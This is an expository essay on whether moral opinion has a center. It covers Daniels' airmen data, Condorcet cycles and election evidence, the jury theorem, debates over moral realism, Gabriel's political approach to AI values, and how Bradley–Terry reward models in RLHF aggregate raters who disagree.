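People disagree widely about moral questions such as divorce and lottery prizes. The claim that moral opinion has no center could mean three different things. The center may be *sparse*, meaning that opinion is densest around the average but hardly anyone is close to the average on every question. It may be *empty*, with people in a ring or in separate camps and few in the middle. Or there may be no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a Condorcet winner can exist when the center is empty and can be missing when opinion has a single dense peak.

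### The airmen who were not average

In 1950 the United States Air Force measured thousands of its flying personnel. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used the results to warn designers against building for the average person. He took ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as approximately average on each measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. Between 24 and 31 percent of the 4,063 men qualified on each measurement except neck size, where 42 percent did. He then went through the measurements one by one and removed everyone who did not qualify.

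The last column of the table shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated to each other.

| Also average in | Men remaining | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 2 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
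| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

No man was average on all ten measurements. If ten traits are independent and 30 percent of people count as average on each, about 6 in a million people (0.3¹⁰) are average on all of them. Body measurements are correlated, so more men remained after each measurement than this calculation predicts, but the correlations were too weak for any to remain after all ten.

Daniels concluded that the average man does not exist, but the airmen could still have been most densely concentrated around the average. Suppose ten independent traits each follow a normal distribution, and we measure how far each person's profile is from the average profile. Only about 1 person in 5,800 is within one standard deviation of the average. A region of the same size and shape anywhere else would contain even fewer people, so the average is still the peak. Few people are near it because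 the region around it has so little volume. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, so most people are about 3 standard deviations from the average even though the density falls steadily with distance.

Moral surveys that ask about many things will produce the same result. The British questionnaire on the seven kinds of cooperation had 1,392 participants. If their ratings of the seven values were independent, we would expect 0.3 people, so probably nobody, to be in the middle 30 percent on all seven. The ratings are likely correlated, so the real number may be a little higher. Even so, finding that almost nobody holds the average set of moral views would not be evidence that a society is divided.

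### What an empty center would look like

If people answer two questions and their profiles form a ring, the average profile is in the middle of the ring, where there is nobody. The answers to each question would pile up toward both ends of the scale, which would be a hint that the middle is empty. With more questions, this hint disappears. If people are spread evenly over a hollow sphere in three dimensions, the answers to each question have a flat distribution, and in four or more dimensions they have a single peak in the middle. A researcher who looked at a long questionnaire one question at a time could therefore find a peak at the center of every scale and miss that the center of the whole space is empty.

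It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and take an ordinary cloud with one peak for a ring. In the ten-trait example, nine out of ten people are between 2.0 and 4.3 standard deviations from the average, so a chart of these distances has a hump around 3 and almost nothing near 0. To tell a cloud from a ring, a researcher has to compare the number of people per unit of volume or check how much the distances vary, since in a thin shell everyone is about equally far from the average.

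Some single moral questions have a nearly empty center. Few Americans chose anything between splitting a lottery prize equally and leaving the winner with everything. Evidence on whole profiles is scarcer and tends to suggest that the center is occupied. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, but this doesn't imply that people form a ring. They would do so only if nearly everyone had strong priorities and every direction on the circle was popular, and the average of their profiles would then show no priorities. Magun and colleagues' six-class analysis of Europeans found a large class with weak preferences, which suggests that the center is not empty. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the class may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

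### Consistent people and circular majorities

The third problem concerns choices, and it can arise even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three doctors must agree on which patient gets a donated kidney. Patient A is the youngest, B is the sickest and C has waited the longest.

- The first doctor ranks them A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Whichever patient gets the kidney, two of the three doctors would have preferred someone else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whoever sets the agenda has power because the order of the votes determines the result. If the doctors first vote between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins.

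The circle does not require an even split. If 40 percent of a population have the first doctor's ranking, 35 percent the second's and 25 percent the third's, A beats B with 65 percent, B beats C with 75 percent and C beats A with 60 percent. The favorite option in the most common ranking, A, loses to C by 20 points. An empty center also doesn't always produce a circle. If 60 percent of people belong to one moral camp and 40 percent to an opposed one, the center is empty, but the larger camp's favorite beats every other option.

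Anyone who pools many people's rankings, including developers who train AI systems on human comparisons, has to break such circles somehow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this kind of training as an implicit voting rule.

### Why a single scale prevents the problem

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that circles cannot occur if people's preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The favorite of the median person, who has half the population on each side, then beats every alternative. If someone proposes an option further to the right, the median person and everyone to their left form a majority against it. The same holds in reverse for proposals to the left.

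Black's condition of single-peaked preferences is about how each person ranks the options, not how many people share a favorite, so it can hold even when the distribution of favorites has more than one peak. When the workers' pay depended on merit, for example, Americans' choices probably had two peaks, at 4–2 and 6–0. But if everyone who chose an intermediate division favored 4–2, and everyone preferred divisions closer to their own favorite, 4–2 would beat the equal split by 85 to 15 and the 6–0 division by 63 to 37.

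Some moral preferences do not fit on a line in this way. A person may think the state should conscript everyone or no one, and that drafting only a few is the worst option because it is unfair to them. On a line from no conscription to full conscription, her preferences have a peak at each end.

### Two or more dimensions

Options often differ in more than one respect, and then there is usually no median. For example, if three people's positions form the corners of a triangle and each person prefers options closer to their own position, a majority can defeat any policy. Moving a policy from a point inside the triangle straight toward one of the sides brings it closer to the people at both ends of that side, so two of the three will vote for the change. This also works for policies on the sides or at the corners, because no point lies on all three sides.

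Charles Plott found in 1967 that avoiding this generally requires people to be balanced in pairs on exactly opposite sides of some point, which almost never happens in a real population. Richard McKelvey then showed that without that balance, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even to one that everyone considers worse than the starting point.

Balance depends on symmetry, not on how many people are in the middle. If people were spread evenly around a ring, the center would beat every alternative by majority vote even though nobody is there. A perfectly bell-shaped distribution in nine dimensions would also have a winner at its center, but a lopsided distribution with one peak usually would not.

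Even a population with no median has a weaker kind of center, called a *centerpoint*. In *d* dimensions, every straight cut through this point leaves at least 1/(*d* + 1) of the people on each side (counting those exactly on the cut). In one dimension the guaranteed share is a half, and the centerpoint is the median. In two dimensions it is a third, and in nine, the number of factors in the Moral Machine, it is a tenth. If people prefer options closer to their own position, at least that share will vote against any proposal to move away from the centerpoint. With nine dimensions, this guarantees only that no more than 90 percent of people will prefer any particular alternative.

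This is the worst case, which arises when people form *d* + 1 equal groups at the corners of a shape like the triangle. The guarantee is much better if there are no separate groups. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff proved that under certain conditions, the average voter's favorite option cannot lose under a rule that requires a 64 percent majority to replace it, however many dimensions there are. These conditions hold for a bell-shaped cloud but not for a population of separate camps. The shape of a distribution therefore limits how badly majority voting can behave. If people's moral profiles form one smooth hill, the average view might lose to some alternatives, but none would win 64 percent of the vote against it.

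### How often do majorities go in circles?

Studies of real electorates have found few circles, though theorists long expected them to be common. If each voter's ranking is drawn at random, with every order equally likely, a large electorate will have no Condorcet winner about 9 percent of the time with three options and 37 percent with seven. But *Behavioural social choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, reports that two earlier analyses of surveys and ballots found virtually no evidence of circles. One of these, *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners* (Regenwetter and Grofman, 1998), found a consistent majority order in six of seven sets of election data.

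Regenwetter and colleagues argue that the random model misled theorists because it assumes an exact tie between every pair of options in the population. Chance then decides which option wins each pair, however many voters there are, and sometimes the results form a circle. But if even 51 percent of the population prefers A to B, a sample of 100,000 people will almost certainly show a majority for A.

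In a 2014 review, Van Deemen was more cautious and called the matter unsettled. By then there had been only 47 studies covering 265 elections. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) cites Van Deemen's remark that these studies mostly concerned large elections.

The broadest study since then has largely supported the optimists, at least for national politics. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and counted the majorities for every pair. The only circle at the top was in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties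 or candidates and found circles in five, compared with the roughly 700 that random rankings would have produced.

In most of these elections, people's ratings varied along two or three dimensions, so a single left-right scale doesn't explain the absence of circles. Barbaro and Kurella point to a looser pattern, in which voters seldom rank the middle party of any three last. This is usually enough to prevent circles. Having only a handful of parties to choose from also makes circles less likely. Plott and McKelvey assumed that someone can propose any point in the space, including the exact compromise that would defeat the current policy.

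Actual ranked ballots show nearly the same pattern. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. One exception was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Circles also occur in opinion polls. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one among Danish voters choosing a preferred prime minister.

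Winners are less common outside politics. Only 74 percent of 22,309 small online polls in Todd and Volić's data had one. Ties may explain many of the missing winners, since the polls with a winner averaged just 33 ballots. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from circles. Across its whole collection, which treats the Tour de France as an election, 86 percent had an outright winner and another 8 percent had an option that tied at least once but never lost. In the remaining 6 percent, every option lost to some other, which is possible only if there is a circle. For rankings of cities, that figure was 35 percent. The rarity of circles in national elections therefore reflects how voters see parties, and may not carry over to other subjects.

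### Does discussion put people on the same scale?

If single-peaked preferences prevent circles, discussion might help by getting people to see the options in the same order. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same survey again. The researchers looked for the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most people, and measured the share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on it.

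Across thirteen issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on little-discussed issues, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity, and by 12 on moderately familiar ones. It did not rise on three prominent issues (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and the New Haven airport). Where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that people were learning and not just copying politicians. In Texas, for example, they could learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between.

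The participants did not come to agree on what to do. The concentration of first choices increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues conclude that people can come to agree on what their disagreement is about without resolving it.

Some philosophers object that a shared view of what an issue is about is a lot to expect of a society with many moral outlooks. One person may see abortion as a question about killing and another as a question about a woman's control of her body. But it may be enough for them to agree on how to order the possible laws, from strictest to most permissive. If most people used that order and preferred the laws nearest their own position, there would be a median law. Priorities among values are less likely to have a median, because family, courage, fairness and property have no obvious order.

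### Has anyone tried this with moral questions?

None of the issues in the Deliberative Polls was presented as a moral question, and the election studies concern parties and candidates. Some researchers have applied voting theory to moral choices, but in ways that could not reveal how common circles are. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) models people's preferences so that the options always form a single order of dominance, and standard voting rules then pick the top option. Modeling preferences this way makes circles impossible, as does any method that ranks options by giving each a single score.

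*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* comes closer. In each of its 60 simulated elections with Moral Machine data, at least one of the 100 options had every country's approval, judging by the moral weights fitted to each country. It also used 301 people's views on how much eight features should count in allocating kidneys. Among 100 imaginary patients, there was never one whom all 301 would approve, but a majority-based rule typically selected patients whom at least 96 percent would approve. This indicates that people broadly agree on which features count in a patient's favor. But the test is easy, because a few of 100 randomly generated patients will score well on almost everything. A circle is most likely in hard cases, where one patient is younger and another is sicker.

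For some moral questions, we can infer that a winner exists without a special study, because an option that more than half of people rank first cannot lose a majority vote against any other option. Equal treatment of men and women had such a majority among Bigman and Gray's participants, as did an equal split of the lottery prize among Norwegians. The existence of a winner is in doubt only where no option has an outright majority, or where people have to rank whole sets of principles.

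The sparse center is therefore the only kind of centerlessness that applies widely to moral judgment, and it follows almost automatically when people differ in many partly independent ways. Evidence supports an empty center on a few single questions but not for whole moral profiles. No published work appears to have tested whether majority preferences among moral priorities form a cycle, but the data for a first attempt already exist. Barbaro and Kurella's method needs only ratings of several options by the same people. Researchers could use the British adults' ratings of the seven kinds of cooperation, or the ratings that Magun and colleagues used to sort Europeans into classes. They could turn these ratings into rankings and count which value in each pair the majority ranks higher. The count would be imperfect, because a person who rates family at 80 and fairness at 75 might still put fairness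 first when the two conflict. A better survey would ask people directly which value should give way.

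## Whether the most common judgment has moral authority

On some moral questions, a majority prefers one option to every alternative, but that option can still be wrong. Bigman and Gray, whose experiments let people choose equal treatment, imagine that the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between killing black people and killing white people. The pooled choices might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars.

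In this version, people's choices differ from the judgment they would endorse, and a better survey would solve the problem. In a harder version, most people say that cars should favor one race when they are asked directly and given time to think. Anyone who thinks the most common judgment has moral authority must either accept this result or explain why this case is different.

"Authority" could mean two things here. The most common judgment might be evidence of what is right, or it might be legitimate for a government or company to act on that judgment because it is the most common, whether or not it is right.

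### From a majority to the truth

The argument that common opinion is evidence of what is right has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The moral question has a correct answer, which does not depend on how people vote.
2. Each person is more likely to judge correctly than incorrectly.
3. People's errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.
4. Therefore, the majority in a large population is almost certainly right.

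The conclusion follows from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, now called the *jury theorem*. It applies to a choice between two answers. If an odd number *n* of people each judge correctly with probability *p*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. The judges are like tosses of a biased coin. The more tosses there are, the more surely the side that the coin favors will come up most often.

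| Number of judges | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.51 | *p* = 0.49 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 47% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 42% | 2% |
| 10,001 | nearly 100% | 98% | 2% | nearly 0% |

With 101 judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. In a large enough group, the majority is almost certain to be wrong if each judge is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

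When there are three or more answers, the most common one may also lack a majority, with only 40 percent support, for example. Similar theorems cover this case, but they require each person to be more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one.

### Is there anything to be right about?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says that all jury theorems assume correct answers exist, and calls this premise philosophically controversial. Many moral questions are partly factual. For example, whether the death penalty is right may depend on whether it deters murder, and people can be right or wrong about that. The dispute is over the rest of the question, which has a correct answer only if there are moral facts.

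According to the encyclopedia entry, the theorem would also work if societies construct moral facts, provided they do so before the vote. It would not work if "right" just meant "what this majority decides". Every majority would then be right by definition, including one that endorsed racist cars, and its opinion would not be evidence of any separate moral fact.

### Do people judge better than chance?

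Researchers can look up the answer to a factual question, such as which of two cities is larger, and count how many people got it right. They can't do this for moral questions, because there is no set of answers that everyone accepts.

The votes alone cannot show whether people are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 60 percent of a large population favors one of two policies. We would expect this split if each person had a 0.6 chance of being right and the popular policy was correct, but also if each person had a 0.4 chance of being right and the popular policy was wrong. A 98 percent majority can be explained in the same two ways. So people who cite a moral consensus as evidence need a separate reason to trust the judgment of those who hold it.

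That trust may be reasonable only for some questions. Most people probably judge well whether a neighbor has treated them cruelly, because they know the facts and have long experience. They may judge badly when the right answer would require them to give something up or when they have absorbed a prejudice. If most voters share a racial prejudice, each may be more likely to be wrong than right about whom the car should save, and adding more voters would make the wrong result more likely.

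### Errors that people share

Independence is the hardest premise to defend. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying each other, but their votes are still correlated if the same things influenced them. The encyclopedia entry lists shared evidence, language and concepts among these common causes. Moral judgments have many more, including parents, schools, religions and laws.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 105 judges are split equally among five cultures, each adopts their own culture's view, and each culture independently has a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is then right only 68 percent of the time, because the 105 judges provide just five independent judgments.

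In a more realistic case, culture influences people's answers without determining them. Suppose a society's traditions help people on three quarters of moral questions, where each person is right 70 percent of the time, and mislead them on the rest, where each is right 30 percent of the time. On average, people are right 60 percent of the time, as in Condorcet's favorable case. But the majority in a very large group will be right on only 75 percent of the questions, and adding more people from the same society will not raise that figure.

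Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, under which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". It weakens the assumption that people always beat chance, requiring only that they do so more often than not.

The theorem supports giving some weight to common opinion, and more when the people who agree have little else in common. Curry and his coauthors found praise for helping kin in societies on several continents, which is better evidence than an equally large majority within one country. But those societies share at least one influence, human evolution.

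### Mackie's argument and the test of ideal conditions

If agreement is evidence of moral truth, disagreement might be evidence against it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie published the best-known version of this idea, the *argument from relativity*, in 1977. He was arguing against *moral realism*, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Mackie acknowledged that scientists disagree too, but he attributed this to inadequate evidence. He argued that moral codes vary because people live differently. His example was that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He found this more plausible than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values and most perceive them badly.

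The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that Mackie's explanation does not by itself rule out moral truths. Monogamy could be objectively good or bad even if people approve of it because they practice it. At most, the argument shows that we do not need moral facts to explain why codes differ. To use it as direct evidence against realism, Mackie's followers must add that people could discover any moral facts that existed, so opinion should converge under good conditions.

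Many realists accept this addition but deny that present disagreement tells us much. People may disagree because they are misinformed, biased or careless, or because their circumstances differ. On this view, the only disagreement that counts against realism is the kind that would survive among people who were fully informed, impartial and rational. (The proposal that AI should follow people's "extrapolated volition" depends on a similar hypothetical.)

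In 2008, the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias accepted this test and argued that some actual disagreements would probably pass it. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes their two main examples. One is the "culture of honor" among white people in the American South. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Nisbett and Cohen received 112 replies. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but there was no regional difference for the thief. Doris and Plakias doubted that southerners were irrational, partial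 or mistaken about the facts.

In the other example, students read about a town where a mob will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities frame an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong and Chinese students tended to say it was right, although the two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer.

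Neither example clearly passes the test. Fitzpatrick reports the objection that southerners may only be more forgiving of violence than northerners, or differ in how far they would permit it, so the two regions' judgments could belong to a single broad peak. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they also cared about his liberty but weighed it differently against public order. Fitzpatrick's own reply is that most moral judgments are quick intuitions that people absorb from their surroundings. Many realists take moral inquiry to mean revising one's judgments by looking for principles that fit them all. Few people have done this, so we do not know whether these disagreements would survive it.

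Surveys of present opinion cannot settle this, because what matters is how judgments would be distributed after ideal reflection. The Deliberative Polls did not generally bring participants closer to the same first choice, but this is only weak evidence about that distribution, because a weekend of discussion is far from ideal reflection.

### What each shape would show

Some realists argue in the other direction, from agreement to truth. Michael Smith, for example, notes that people once argued intensely about slavery and now largely agree. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that such convergence may have explanations that do not involve objective moral facts. Conquest or trade, for instance, could spread one culture's values everywhere. The paper treats such explanations as plausible enough to block the inference from agreement to truth, but not as proven.

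Evolution could also produce a single peak. If humans who helped their relatives and returned favors left more descendants, people everywhere would approve of these things whether or not they are objectively good. Nearly everyone likes sugar for a similar reason, and nobody concludes that sweetness is an objective value. This explanation does not refute realism either, because evolution also gave humans the ability to tell two predators from three, which tracks a fact. The size of the peak does not help to show whether approving of kindness is more like counting or more like tasting sugar.

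Several peaks are also poor evidence for *relativism*, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. When two camps disagree, one or both may be mistaken. In *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, Jonas (2019) observes that mathematicians disagree about fundamental axioms, though she cautions that the comparison with morality is not simple. Camps can also form around different values that are all genuine. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* accepts that honor norms differ radically from liberal ones, but takes their lasting appeal as a sign that there are many values, not that there are no moral truths.

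Relativists must also decide whose standards count. If a society's standards count, relativism does not fit the separate peaks that researchers have found within countries, such as those among Americans for splitting a lottery prize equally and for leaving it all with the winner. If each person's own standards count, two people who seem to disagree about eating meat may both be saying something true, and it is hard to explain what they disagree about. Some relativists answer that the two people's attitudes conflict, rather than their beliefs.

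Philosophers of every persuasion can explain every shape:

| Shape of opinion | If there are objective moral truths | If truth depends on standards | If there are no moral truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | Most people are near the truth, or share an error | Most people have similar standards | Evolution or common needs produced similar attitudes |
| Several peaks | At least one camp is mistaken, or each stresses a different genuine value | The camps have different standards | Different ways of life produced different attitudes |
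| No center | The question is hard, or has no definite answer | Standards vary from person to person | Attitudes vary in many independent ways |

The shape of the distribution may matter more for what people can claim to know. Sarah McGrath argues that your moral belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She also treats being an outlier as a reason to doubt a person's judgment. Her argument therefore threatens beliefs on which informed opinion is fairly evenly divided, but not those that only a few people reject. The racial bias case shows the danger of going by numbers alone, because where nearly everyone endorses the bias, the few who object are the outliers.

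A realist can say this majority is mistaken. A relativist who ties moral truth to a society's standards must say the bias is right in that society, unless the society's deeper standards condemn it. For Mackie, the policy is neither objectively right nor objectively wrong, so the majority's approval cannot make it right. Philosophers who think moral judgments express attitudes can condemn the policy without contradiction, since disapproving of something does not commit a person to any claim about how many others disapprove.

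### Legitimacy instead of truth

The political philosopher John Rawls offered a way to proceed without settling these disputes. He thought that free people would always hold reasonable but conflicting views about how to live, and that evidence and argument would not bring them to agree. They could still accept common principles for a limited purpose, such as governing a state, each for their own religious or philosophical reasons. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*.

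*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies the idea to AI. Gabriel argues that someone who discovered the true moral theory probably could not convince everyone else of it, and that building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore considers the problem "political not metaphysical", in the sense that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair.

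This kind of legitimacy depends on an overlapping consensus, the principles that people in every part of the distribution can accept, rather than on where most people fall. Suppose 60 percent of people accept principles A and B, and the other 40 percent accept B and C. The most common view includes A, but B is the only principle everyone accepts. The number of peaks doesn't show how many principles people share, since two distant camps may share many and people in one broad peak may share few.

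Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which people defend on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds. But the more guidance a set of rights provides, the less support it tends to have. Rights against violence are widely popular but leave most decisions open, whereas rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance but have less support. People can also agree on a principle in name only. Gabriel cites an analysis which found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but with substantially different interpretations.

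One of two other routes Gabriel considers is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. People who didn't know their own race would have no reason to accept a car that favors one race over another. On other questions, the result depends on further assumptions. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and arrived at utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total or average welfare, while Rawls concluded that inequalities must benefit the worst off.

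The other route is voting, which shows that people have actually endorsed a principle rather than that they would under imaginary conditions, but a majority could vote for the racist car. Gabriel accepts that designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even widely supported ones, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise bases the authority of shared standards on fair and impartial agreement, not on people's existing preferences.

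These safeguards rule out the racist policy by assuming that people are free and equal. Rawls and Gabriel start from that premise rather than deriving it from a count of opinions. A person who rejects it can object that the political approach has taken a moral position after all. Defenders of the approach can reply that they need only this one commitment, which people with very different moral theories can share, and that without it there would be no reason to give everyone's opinion equal weight.

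## What reward learning does when people disagree

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments have to combine those judgments, whether or not they have decided which ones should have authority. The usual method treats raters' choices as noisy reports of one shared set of preferences. When raters want different things, the resulting ranking may match neither what most raters prefer nor what would benefit them most on average. The harm depends partly on how strongly people on each side care, which comparisons between answers record poorly.

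### One score for each answer

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers to prompts. They then adjust a language model to write high-scoring answers while keeping it fairly close to its original behavior.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chawla and colleagues also used to analyze the Moral Machine. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers A is

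1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. If A is 1 unit ahead, it wins 73 percent of the time, and if it is 4 units ahead, it wins 98 percent of the time. During training, a computer searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. When there are only two answers and a share *p* of comparisons go to A, A's fitted lead is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

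According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the formula assumes that each answer has a single underlying reward, that every rater perceives this reward with some random error, and that each rater picks the answer that seems better. Two raters can then choose differently only because their errors differ. This assumption is reasonable when raters are looking for the answer with fewer spelling mistakes, but less so when they are judging moral advice.

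### A minority that cares more

Suppose someone discovers that a friend's wife is having an affair and asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A is to tell the friend, and answer B is to urge the wife to tell him herself. Sixty percent of raters prefer A by 2 units, 40 percent prefer B by 4, and each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own preferences.

The average utility of A minus that of B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B is better on average. But raters in the first group choose A 88.1 percent of the time and raters in the second group choose it 1.8 percent of the time, so A wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018, or 53.6 percent, of the comparisons. The fitted model therefore puts A ahead by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14, which has the wrong sign. More comparisons from the same population would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

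The error arises because a rater who already chooses B almost every time can't choose it much more often if she cares more. Even if the minority preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, the fitted model would still favor A by 0.11.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how this discounting works more generally. Under certain assumptions about the data, the fitted preferences are an average of people's preferences, weighted by the variance of each person's choices. People with strong preferences choose more predictably, so they get less weight than people who are nearly indifferent. In the example, the variance is 0.105 for a rater in the majority and 0.018 for one in the minority, about a sixth as much.

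*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most of the customers have high incomes and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but could leave poorer students unable to afford college.

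These results are errors only if a system should maximize average utility, which requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Someone who thinks each person's preference should count equally, however strong it is, may be content with A in the affair example. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But majority rule doesn't justify the fitted model either, because the model can also overrule the majority when there are three or more answers.

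### The vote inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that with enough data, and with every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it could be compared with.

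Suppose the chatbot has a third possible answer, C, which is to say nothing. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that raters always choose according to their rankings.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the friend | – | wins 60% | wins 60% | 60% |
| B: urge the wife to tell him | wins 40% | – | wins 100% | 70% |
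| C: say nothing | wins 40% | wins 0% | – | 20% |

A majority ranks A first, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but the reward model gives B the highest score. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 units ahead of A, which implies that A wins 42 percent of comparisons with B, but it wins 60 percent. B scores well because everyone prefers it to C. If developers removed C, which nobody ranks first, A would score highest.

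B may be a sensible compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on which answers were in the pool, and raters can manipulate it. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40 percent and A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank answers the same way if hidden differences act like ordinary noise, shifting the utility of each answer independently and by the same distribution. Differences between moral camps are unlikely to meet this condition, because a person's views on one answer usually help predict her views on similar answers. The researchers also prove that the two rankings can differ even when, in every pair of answers, a majority prefers the one with the higher average utility.

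The researchers also found signs of hidden context in real training data. Raters had judged half of a public dataset by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and a reward model was trained on both halves without information about which standard applied. The researchers tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 52 percent for one trained only on the helpfulness half. The conflict came from two sets of instructions, so it could have arisen even if all the raters had the same values.

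### Two camps and a compromise between them

Knowing that opinion has two peaks is not enough to tell whether a compromise is a good idea. Suppose half a population is at −1 on a moral scale and half is at +1, and a system has to adopt one position for everyone. People lose more the further the system's position is from their own.

| Loss for each person | Average loss at the middle (0) | Average loss at either end |
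|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 2 |
| Square root of distance | 1 | 0.71 |

Suppose people split evenly between two positions 2 units apart. The midpoint is 1 unit from everyone, while either end is 0 units from half the people and 2 units from the rest. If loss is the square of distance, the average loss is 1 at the midpoint and 2 at either end, so the midpoint is better. If loss is the square root of distance, the average is still 1 at the midpoint but about 0.71 at either end, so it is better to satisfy one camp completely. People's losses may follow the square root when a compromise violates a principle and a larger violation seems hardly worse. If opinion instead had one symmetric peak at the midpoint, the midpoint would be best under either kind of loss.

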